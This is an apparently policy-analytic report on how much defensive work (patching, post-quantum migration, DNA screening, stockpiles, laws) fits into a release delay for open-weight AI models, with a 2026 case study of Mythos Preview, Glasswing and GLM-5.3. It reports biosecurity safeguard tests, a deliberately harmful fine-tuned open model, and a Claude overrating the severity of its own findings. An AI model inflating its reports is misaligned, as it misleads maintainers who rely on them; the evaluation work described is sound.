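Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a security fix private until it is ready to release, and moving fixes more quickly from test versions to the main release. Mozilla already describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements, without details of the flaws, but GLM-5.3 still recognised them. Withholding the code itself should work better, though this is awkward for a project whose code is public. It also stops protecting users once the fix is released, because the Windows results suggest that attackers can then study the finished program. After that, users' safety depends on how quickly they install the fix.

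Repairing more flaws can thus briefly make slow users less safe, because each published fix gives attackers a hint about a flaw those users haven't patched. Leaving the flaws alone would be worse for most people, because an attacker with an equally good model could find them without a hint. If the fixes come out while only closed models can exploit the flaws quickly, slow users have until the open model's release to install them. They have almost no time if the fixes and the open weights come out in the same week.

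### Equipment that nobody can update

Xiao and colleagues say that industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances are the most likely to be attacked through old flaws. Many of these are hard to patch, such as the control systems of a water plant that can't stop for an update. If the manufacturer no longer supplies fixes, the owner has to replace the device or keep attackers from reaching it.

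No good general figure exists for how long replacement takes, but a device's working life gives a rough idea. If a hospital replaces scanners after ten years and buys them at an even rate, it replaces 5% in six months and 20% in two years. An emergency budget would speed this up if manufacturers had enough scanners to sell. A delay of a few months also gives the hospital time to list its old devices and separate them from the internet and the rest of its network, which doesn't fix their flaws but makes them harder to reach.

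### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Cryptography is the clearest case of adaptation that takes years. When a browser connects to a bank's server, the two first agree on a secret key, a step called key establishment. Digital signatures let the browser check that it has reached the bank, and let a device check that an update came from its manufacturer. Key establishment and digital signatures both depend on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve.

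A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that common public-key cryptography relies on. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved post-quantum methods, which use different mathematics. Organisations now have to find and replace the old methods everywhere they use them. A new method of key establishment works only once the computers at both ends support it.

The White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets dates for the most important civilian federal systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the order moved the government's deadline for completing the switch to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030, and that Google is aiming for 2029. Even the official guidance on what an inventory of cryptography should contain isn't due until March 2027.

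| Date | What should be quantum-resistant | Months after 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems | 1 |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Under 7 |
| End of 2027 | A pilot project on some of NIST's systems | 13 |
| 2029 | Google's own systems | 25–37 |
| End of 2030 | Key establishment in the most important civilian federal systems | 49 |
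| End of 2031 | Digital signatures in the same systems | 61 |

The US government set its dates with quantum computers in mind, but AI has since made the change more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic methods now used on the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of those methods and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have moved their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027 and plan to finish critical systems sooner.

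They had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called on owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the change immediately. In a joint statement that day, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA also judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies endorsed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but set no common deadline. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to hurry and recommended a "measured approach" for most others.

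Otto connected the NSA's warning with papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published two days earlier, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that the weaknesses are unrelated to those papers. The papers raise a separate concern about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic had found no practical way to break them, but said it was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. An organisation changing its cryptography should therefore make it easy to change again.

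Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the new weaknesses are. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the government had not said which methods were affected, and understands that the experts who know have promised secrecy. The secrecy makes it harder for attackers to repeat the discovery, but also for a bank to decide what to replace first. The NSA has offered some help by telling operators to remove several methods not approved for government use, some of them common on websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

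Keeping a model's weights private protects cryptography less reliably than it protects ordinary software. Someone who learns of a mathematical weakness may be able to exploit it without the model. Two companies have already found such weaknesses independently, so a third could too. Spies are also recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and no upgrade can protect the copies they already have. An upgrade can still protect against forged signatures, because a forged update does harm only if the device accepts the old kind of signature when the attack happens.

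That day may be far off for some devices. The NSA warns that how a device checks its own basic software may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. An owner who buys the wrong equipment in 2027 might have to replace it to complete the switch, which is why the deadline for new purchases comes first.

Willison (2026) quotes a July comment by the cryptographer Matthew Green that AI could hardly have become good at codebreaking at a better time. The world is choosing new cryptographic methods anyway, so AI can expose the weak ones before everybody depends on them. This is a reason to give cryptographers early access to strong models, though that would do less for systems still using the old methods. A six-month delay in releasing an open model would cover about an eighth of the 49 months that federal agencies have to move key establishment to new methods. It could be enough for a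 company that is already most of the way through the switch.

### What fits into each period

The table assumes that defenders get access to the new model on the first day of the delay and that attackers get an equivalent on the last. It uses Verizon's median of 43 days for organisations to install a fix, so a typical organisation can install one in time only if it comes out at least 43 days before the delay ends. A three-month delay therefore leaves about 47 days to find the flaw, write the fix and release it. A two-week delay, like the one for GLM-5.3, is too short for a typical organisation even if the fix is ready on the first day.

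| Time | What defenders can complete | What remains unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | A search of important programs for flaws; one or two weekly browser updates; a Windows fix that is already out, on centrally managed computers | Installation of new fixes in the typical organisation; difficult repairs |
| Three months | Fixes that come out by about day 47, in the typical organisation; a list of devices that can't be updated | The slowest organisations; most replacement of equipment |
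| Six months | Several rounds of finding and fixing; separation of old devices from the internet; the critical cryptography of a well-funded company that started early | About 95% of equipment with a ten-year life; nearly all of the federal change in cryptography |
| Two years | A pilot change of cryptography like NIST's; the whole change at a well-funded company; replacement of about a fifth of equipment with a ten-year life | Key establishment and signatures across government; most long-lived equipment |

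## What can biosecurity and wider society achieve in months?

Teran (2026) warns in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that biological weaknesses are far harder to patch than software. A browser maker can send a repair to millions of computers within a week, but nobody can update human bodies that way. In six months, a country could buy large numbers of masks and prepare its hospitals to test drugs. Setting up DNA order screening and disease monitoring has taken years, as have building vaccine factories and making most changes in law and public habits.

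### How far behind are open models in biology?

The lag of open models behind closed ones is much less certain in biology than in hacking. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking and warned against inferring anything about other abilities from that result. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, puts the lag at around four months in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, but describes no biological test behind the figure. The figure matches the average lag that Epoch AI found for general ability. SecureBio could calculate a biological lag the same way Epoch calculated the general one, because SecureBio's public dashboard includes a biology index that uses the same method as Epoch's general index.

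The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks, and that it refused none of the biology tasks, all of which had both peaceful and harmful uses. These tests are better evidence than a general index, but they compare only one open model with two closed ones.

In an older experiment, OpenAI trained a deliberately harmful version of gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model released nearly four months before gpt-oss. On most of the tests, other open models came close to this version but didn't match it. The best open models in 2025 were therefore probably at least that far behind closed ones in biology,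 though the experiment can't show how much further.

The choice of test also affects the answer. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that LAB-Bench, a common biology test, was not designed to measure dangerous abilities. Some LAB-Bench questions require a model to find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, although a real user could look up the correct version. The Virology Capabilities Test measures practical knowledge that scientists usually learn in the lab. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on this test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. An open model could match closed models on textbook biology and still be well behind them on a practical test like this.

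Even a high score on the harder test doesn't mean a beginner could do the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) urges caution about such results, including a finding that beginners with AI did 4.16 times as well on biology tasks at a computer as those without it. The effect was much smaller in a real laboratory, where Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without AI models. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Later models may help more. Teran considers such trials far more informative than written tests, because they measure what people can do with AI's help.

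Open and closed models differ more clearly in their safeguards than in their ability. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 prompts, all written by specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 249 for everyone, answer another 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, for anyone. Among 52 models, the most cautious closed ones refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open model refused fewer than half. Developers of closed models can also improve safeguards after release. During the three months when SecureBio was finishing the study, Google added blocks to its interface, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30%.

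CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how often the model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were right.

Developers of closed models have already been warning about this ability. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind SecureBio's test, reports similar concern about Opus 4.8, which stayed below Anthropic's threshold for helping experts develop new kinds of weapon. Defenders have therefore had more than 18 months of warning, over three times as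 long as a six-month delay would give them.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies. Companies that screen these orders check the requested sequence and the customer before shipping anything. Toner includes screening in her list of biological defences, which she offers only as a sketch because she isn't an expert in the field.

The US government first published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. In October 2023 President Biden ordered screening rules tied to federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise them. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the current system as workable for federally funded science and recommends that Congress extend screening to everyone else. Screening was still voluntary for much of the market in February 2026, sixteen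 years after the first guidance, when Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require DNA companies to screen orders and verify customers.

Specialists expect the rest to take years too. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. By then, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA, or desktop machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of sellers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, without DNA becoming expensive or hard to get for legitimate customers.

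A willing company could start screening orders within six months, since free software for this already exists. Companies that don't want to screen would need a legal obligation or pressure from their customers. Congress could in principle pass an existing bill in six months, but officials would then have to write detailed rules and companies would need time to comply. The rules might also soon need revising. Teran reports that critics say the bill relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, which may not be enough once AI can design unfamiliar ones. They want research into software that assesses what a sequence does.

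American law could also affect sellers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. That would be quicker than negotiating with every government, but Congress would have to act first, and Hopkins lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

### Masks and disease monitoring

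Of the items on Toner's list, protective equipment benefits most from a few months' notice. A good mask works against many airborne diseases, so a government can buy masks before anyone knows which disease will spread. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, tight-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles. The health department estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year.

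Manufacturers expanded production fairly quickly. 3M raised its US output of respirators from 22 million a month in January 2020 to 95 million a month by the end of the year. Six months at the higher rate would produce 570 million, more than 47 times the original stockpile but only about 16% of the estimated need. A six-month head start would therefore protect hospital staff much better than it would protect the whole population.

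Buying before an emergency is also cheaper. Britain's health department spent about £12 billion on protective equipment in the first year of the pandemic and later wrote off £8.7 billion of it, including £4.7 billion because prices had fallen since the purchase. But stockpiles have to be replenished. Respirators usually have a shelf life of about five years, so any that governments still hold from 2020 and 2021 have expired or soon will.

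Disease monitoring takes longer because it needs laboratories, trained staff and agreements to share data. The United States began a national programme to test sewage for the Covid virus in September 2020, and about 17 months later, in February 2022, it had a little over 400 testing sites. A country can also lose this defence much faster than it can build it. England built a programme covering most of its population, then closed it in 2022.

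The value of monitoring comes from the speed at which epidemics grow. If infections double every $d$ days and a government responds $x$ days earlier, the number of people infected when it responds falls by a factor of

$$2^{x/d}.$$

If infections double every five days, officials who respond ten days earlier would face a quarter as many. They gain this advantage only if they act on the first signal, and a programme that tests only for known diseases may miss a new one.

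Six months would be enough to add sampling sites, at airports for example, where laboratories already have spare capacity, but if the American sewage programme is a fair guide, it would not be enough to build a national network from nothing. In August 2026 a Harvard group was still proposing how to finance and build a continuous monitoring system. Its proposal, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), uses Covid as a stress test to diagnose the failures of the existing system.

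### Vaccines and drugs

Covid gives the best evidence of how quickly medicine can respond when money is plentiful and the need is obvious.

| Days after 11 January 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 65 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 157 | A British trial finds that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduces deaths among severely ill patients |
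| 198 | Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech start their large vaccine trials |
| 326 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 711 | The United States authorises Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill |

Six months after scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus, doctors had one existing drug that helped and no vaccine that had completed a large trial. Production then took at least another year. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses by the end of 2021, but roughly four in ten people worldwide, and about nine in ten in the poorest countries, had still not had a first dose.

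In 2021 the G7 governments took up the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Covid vaccines took more than three times as long. The plan depends on doing much of the work in the years before a threat appears, by developing trial vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping factories and clinical trial networks ready.

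Expanding vaccine production is slow partly because factories take years to build. Construction of Moderna's vaccine factory in England began in 2023, and the factory opened in September 2025. If a new plant takes about 30 months, a six-month head start covers a fifth of that time. A government could do more in six months by paying existing factories to keep spare capacity.

Toner also suggests a universal flu vaccine, which would work against many strains, and drugs that act against many viruses. These would be especially useful because doctors could have them before an outbreak. In May 2025 the US health department planned to begin trials of a universal flu vaccine in 2026 and hoped for approval in 2029. Even on that schedule, delaying an AI model by a few months would cover little of the remaining work.

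New drugs can take longer still. Pfizer needed almost two years to get Paxlovid authorised, even though its chemists started from a molecule the company had designed after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The steroid result came much sooner because the drug already existed and British hospitals could quickly enrol thousands of patients in a single trial. A country with six months' notice could set up a similar trial network and stockpile existing antivirals, but it probably couldn't invent a new antiviral.

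AI might make these estimates too pessimistic. In April 2026 OpenAI gave Moderna, the drug company Amgen and other partners early access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. This is similar to giving software makers a closed model to find flaws in their own products. However, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's sequence, and most of the following year went on testing and manufacturing. Teran still sees a significant constraint in the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what laboratories can carry out. Faster design should help more with antiviral drugs, because finding a suitable molecule takes a much larger share of the total time.

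### Laws and habits

Fabricated sexual images show how long a legal response to an open-weight model can take. In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that creates images from text. People retrained it and similar models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Bernardi and colleagues cite such images as an example of harm that open-weight models had already caused by 2024.

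US senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. It made publishing non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, a crime and gave online platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request. That deadline was 45 months after Stable Diffusion was released. A six-month delay in releasing the model would have covered about 13% of that time, provided nobody else had released a comparable model.

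Almost half of those 45 months passed before anyone introduced the bill. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish proactive adaptation, which anticipates a harm, from reactive adaptation, which responds to it, and the bill was clearly reactive. If the senators had introduced the same bill on the day of the release, the platforms' deadline would have come after 23 months instead of 45. That would have saved 22 months, far longer than any delay a developer was likely to accept, but the law still wouldn't have been ready within six months.

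Protection against fraud has been slower. Criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money, but criminals were tricking people into sending money long before AI could do this. The British consumer group Which? formally complained in September 2016 that banks did too little for these victims. Some banks adopted a voluntary code on refunds in May 2019, and compulsory refunds began in October 2024, eight years after the complaint. Refunds give banks a strong reason to question suspicious payments, though they don't stop the deception itself.

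A single organisation can act much sooner. A company could tell its accounts department this week to confirm every large payment by calling a number already on file. A family could agree on a password for emergencies. But millions of households would each have to adopt the habit, and no government can do that for them.

Schools can teach people to be more sceptical, but they change slowly as well. England's government began reviewing its national curriculum in July 2024, and schools are due to start teaching the new version in September 2028, more than four years later. The new version includes lessons on recognising misinformation, but these won't reach today's adults, who send most of the money that fraudsters steal.

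Institutions can respond within months when they already have the necessary powers. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign, and the country held a new election in May 2025. The decision was very controversial. Bernardi and colleagues suggest rerunning elections as one remedy for extreme cases of manipulation with AI. A court without the power to annul an election would have had to wait for a new law, so it would help to know before a delay begins which responses need legislation.

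### Starting at the warning

Suppose a defence takes $R$ months to build. With the warning time $W$, the open-closed lag $L$, the effective delay $E$ and the time $U$ between release and widespread misuse, the defence is ready in time if

$$R \leq W + L + E + U.$$

If a defence takes 36 months to prepare, open models lag closed ones by five months, and misuse takes another two months to spread, then work on the defence has to start 29 months before the first closed model has the ability. If one developer delays its open release and this adds two months, work can start 27 months before. A six-month delay that no rival undercut would reduce the lead time needed to 23 months. People who wait until they see the ability in a closed model would have at most 13 months, even with the six-month delay.

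This makes forecasting more important for biology and legislation than for browsers, but forecasts are sometimes wrong. A government that prepares for an AI danger that never arrives has spent money it could have used elsewhere. If preparation costs $C$, prevents a loss $B$ when the forecast is right, and has other benefits $N$ in any case, it is worth doing when

$$pB + N > C,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecast is right. Masks, disease monitoring and vaccine factories have a large $N$, because they also protect people from natural epidemics. A government can therefore justify them on a fairly uncertain forecast. It needs more confidence to pass a law aimed at one predicted use of AI, especially if the law restricts legitimate activity.

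Teran reports that experts interviewed in early 2026 thought the most transformative development of the next two to five years would probably be AI systems that design molecules, have a laboratory test them and learn from the results in a continuous cycle. Such systems might remove the need for practical laboratory skill, which currently limits what people can do with AI's advice. Sentinel Bio's 2030 targets for DNA screening fall within that period. If the forecast and the targets are both roughly right, screening would arrive only just in time, and starting work on it after someone demonstrates such a system would be too late.

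Governments don't always act on forecasts. In August 2025, three months after Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4, the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used against Covid. Experts told Teran that the field had produced many tests of AI models without first deciding how much risk was acceptable, so the results couldn't readily guide policy. A government could fix this by agreeing in advance how it would respond to a given result. For example, if a laboratory trial showed that a closed model substantially helped beginners, the health department could be obliged to order masks and pay for spare vaccine capacity that month.

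Delaying the release of an open model is most useful when defensive work is already under way. If factories are delivering 95 million respirators a month, each extra month before misuse spreads adds another 95 million to the stockpile, whereas it adds very little to an unfunded vaccine programme.

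## What happened when advanced hacking ability reached open models in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and let only selected defenders use it. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open model with a similar ability to write working attacks. In between, defenders fixed a lot of software, though much more in some products than in others. Many serious flaws and several attacks followed in the autumn. The role of open models in them is mostly unclear, and observers disagree about whether the defenders' head start mattered.

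### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic ran the restricted release through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave partners the model to search important software for flaws. About 50 partners had access at first, and Anthropic expanded the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
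| April | Mozilla fixes 423 security flaws in Firefox |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until the end of the month |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 25 or 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its report on GLM-5.3 |
| 8 October | Anthropic lets open-source projects sign up for AI scans of their code |
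| 12–22 October | GitLab and PHP release urgent fixes for very severe flaws |
| 30 October | Lambert qualifies his claim that an open Mythos would have been "more or less fine" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce weaknesses in internet cryptography, found with unreleased models |

The head start lasted 70 days if GLM-5.2 ended it, and 140 or 143 days if GLM-5.3 did, depending on when Z.ai published its weights. Noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026) gives 25 August, three days before the company's own deadline, while IT Home gives 28 August. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as equal in hacking to a closed model from February, so it did not yet match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came close enough in Anthropic's tests that chance could easily explain the difference. It built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3: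 ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026).

### The Firefox repairs

Firefox is the best-documented case of what defenders did with the time. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. If January was like the months before it, Mozilla fixed about as many flaws in April as in the previous 14 months combined, when it fixed between 360 and 500. Over 100 people contributed code.

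Mythos Preview found most of the flaws. Mozilla credits it with finding 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150 and about 37 more fixed in other releases. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the rest with other AI models or older methods such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual input until it crashes. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that normal use of the browser could trigger them. An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox runs websites in restricted processes. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test which flaws would work in a real attack. It assumes that certain kinds of crash are dangerous and fixes them all. This is a sensible use of engineers' time, but it means nobody knows how many workable attacks the April fixes prevented.

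It is also unclear how much of the gain required a restricted model. Anthropic sent Mozilla an initial set of flaws in February. After fixing them, Mozilla built its own system for finding flaws with AI, checking them and passing them to the right engineers. It first ran the system with Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy, and found many unknown flaws. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla only had to swap it in. A software maker that had no such system in April would have spent part of the head start building one.

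Older defences helped too. Mozilla's engineers had once made a broad change to the browser to deal with a family of similar flaws, instead of fixing them one at a time. According to the logs, the AI repeatedly tried to break out through flaws of this kind and failed. But the work wasn't finished by the autumn, when Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to break into Firefox through a flaw nobody had fixed.

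### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, about two months after the programme began. Outsiders can't tell how many the partners have repaired, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing each flaw, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. The public figures on repairs cover a separate part of the programme, in which Anthropic searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the people who maintain it.

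| Anthropic's open-source findings, early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws listed | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower number of repairs, 217. News coverage such as Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated that number. Cornelißen compared the numbers with Anthropic's dashboard and found that 217 is the count of entries with the status "fixed". The 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to Anthropic's report. The larger figure is the better measure of safety, because a repair protects users whether or not the maintainer replies.

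Even 629 is under 2% of the suspected flaws. But Anthropic had reported only 13% of its list to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they don't know about. They had fixed about 12% of the flaws it did report. Anthropic describes human checking as the slowest step and says it hasn't had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed. The backlog is growing quickly. Anthropic listed 11,813 more findings between early September and early November, while the number with the status "fixed" rose by 15.

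Many of the unchecked findings may be wrong. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings it had checked were valid, but outside firms had checked only about a sixth of the list. "Valid" also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. VulnCheck also cites an analysis in which Claude rated the severity of 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

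In May, the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl has published, it rejected 19 as not security flaws, rated six as low severity and has yet to decide on nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it receives so many. This saves its volunteers work but lets attackers read the reports.

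VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a reason to make a rival source look bad. Cornelißen has an interest too, since he runs a small AI scanning service. His service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with evidence the maintainer could reproduce, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. The comparison is rough because a small number of reports is easier to handle. Still, it suggests defenders would have gained more from the head start if more people had been checking findings.

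### Who was left out

The fifty partners were a small share of the organisations that write or defend important software. Most open-source maintainers got only reports from the model, when Anthropic had time to check and send them. The scanning service they could sign up for opened about six weeks after Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights. By then, both maintainers and attackers with enough computing power could have used GLM-5.3 to search the code for vulnerabilities.

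Z.ai used this exclusion to promote its model. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a limited number of closed-model users. The complaint was still fair, and Anthropic accepts in its own report that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3.

Other people were left out because of the software they run. In October, the developers of PHP, a language many websites are written in, fixed two critical flaws, but only in its four supported versions. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) cites a count of about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported an older version, 59% of those that reported any version. It was not yet certain that the flaws affected those older versions. If they did, the owners would have had to upgrade or take their sites offline, and early access for PHP's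 developers would not have changed that.

### Black October

The two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, caused more alarm than the others behind "Black October" because they could let a stranger run code on a web server.

Defenders found the PHP flaws using closed AI models. A team at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another at Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*. A human audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers had set it aside because they couldn't agree on a fix and nobody could see how to exploit it. The AI models made it practical to exploit.

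The plan was to announce the flaws and the fix together on 22 October. Two days earlier, someone posted on the forum Hacker News that the announcement was coming. The post gave no technical details, but PHP brought the fix forward to the afternoon of 21 October. The PHP Foundation later complained that Calif had let out a video of the exploit and that another company, Chainguard, had published fixes six hours early.

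Silcock, a software blogger who says he isn't a security expert, writes that attackers were using the flaws before the official fix came out. Earlier that day, The Hacker News, a news site unrelated to the forum, had found no reports of exploitation. Both could be right if the attacks began only a few hours before the fix or went unnoticed at first. Many site owners shut down their servers as a precaution. Silcock names Wikimedia, much of the British government and Japanese banking systems among those affected.

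GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code, fixed two flaws in October that both had the maximum severity score of 10. Organisations that had installed the first fix on 12 October were still exposed to the second flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the second flaw dated back 12 years.

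Some of October's disclosures announced repairs. *IBM and Red Hat Fix 400+ Security Vulnerabilities* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the two companies fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. Counting newly published flaws would make October look like a bad month for Java, even though its users became safer once they installed the fixes.

PHP2Shell only partly supports the adaptation argument. Defenders used closed models to find a dangerous flaw first, which is the purpose of early access, but then lost much of their advantage through leaks unrelated to open weights. When defenders find more flaws at once, they have to keep more secrets until the fixes are ready.

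### Flaws, exploits and harm

There is less evidence of attackers exploiting flaws than of flaws being found, and less still of resulting harm. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 flaws in the public CVE catalogue, and knows of attackers exploiting two of them. It sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that become public in any year. If the usual share is 1%, they would typically use four or five of the 442, but chance alone would produce two or fewer about 18% of the time. A low count could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers got to them, which was the purpose of the programme.

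Attackers did quickly exploit other flaws. They exploited one GitLab flaw soon after its disclosure in August (Arghire, 2026, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*) and another within a day of its disclosure in September (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the September flaw (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*).

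In October someone tried to break into the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, an operating system. Alpine's team rebuilt the server and found that updating GitLab had not been enough because the flaw was in a separate component, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

The timing of the attacks doesn't show that GLM-5.3 made them this fast. The August attacks came before Z.ai published the model's weights, though attackers could already have downloaded weaker models. In December 2021, before any model could write such exploits, attackers were using the Log4Shell flaw within a day of its disclosure.

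In August, the security company Dream described an attack on Taiwan's government that comes closer to a documented case, because the attackers used open-source AI agents. But an agent is the software around a model, and an open-source agent can also run on a closed model.

The largest reported loss in this period may be at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that stopped withdrawals at the end of October because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert warns against concluding much from the case, since thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

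### How Lambert, Anthropic and Saxe read the year

Lambert made his original argument on 6 October, about six weeks after Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights. The announcement of Mythos Preview had made it sound like a new class of weapon. GLM-5.3 had since made about the same ability openly available, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He therefore inferred that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, it would have sped up existing trends and caused more incidents, but not a sudden leap in danger. He added that people who warned about open models had in effect made a prediction that looked likely to fail.

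On 30 October Lambert reviewed what those people had actually said. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had called the possibility of criminals getting Mythos an "actual disaster", and Anthropic had said the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Lambert thought this was closer to the truth, although so far the chaos had mostly affected companies running large digital services.

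Lambert conceded that he should have defined "fine" and given more credit to those who had foreseen an unstable period. He now expects that the software industry will have to make an expensive change in how it works. He still thinks people will muddle through and that open models help balance attack and defence. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use Epoch's Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious page.

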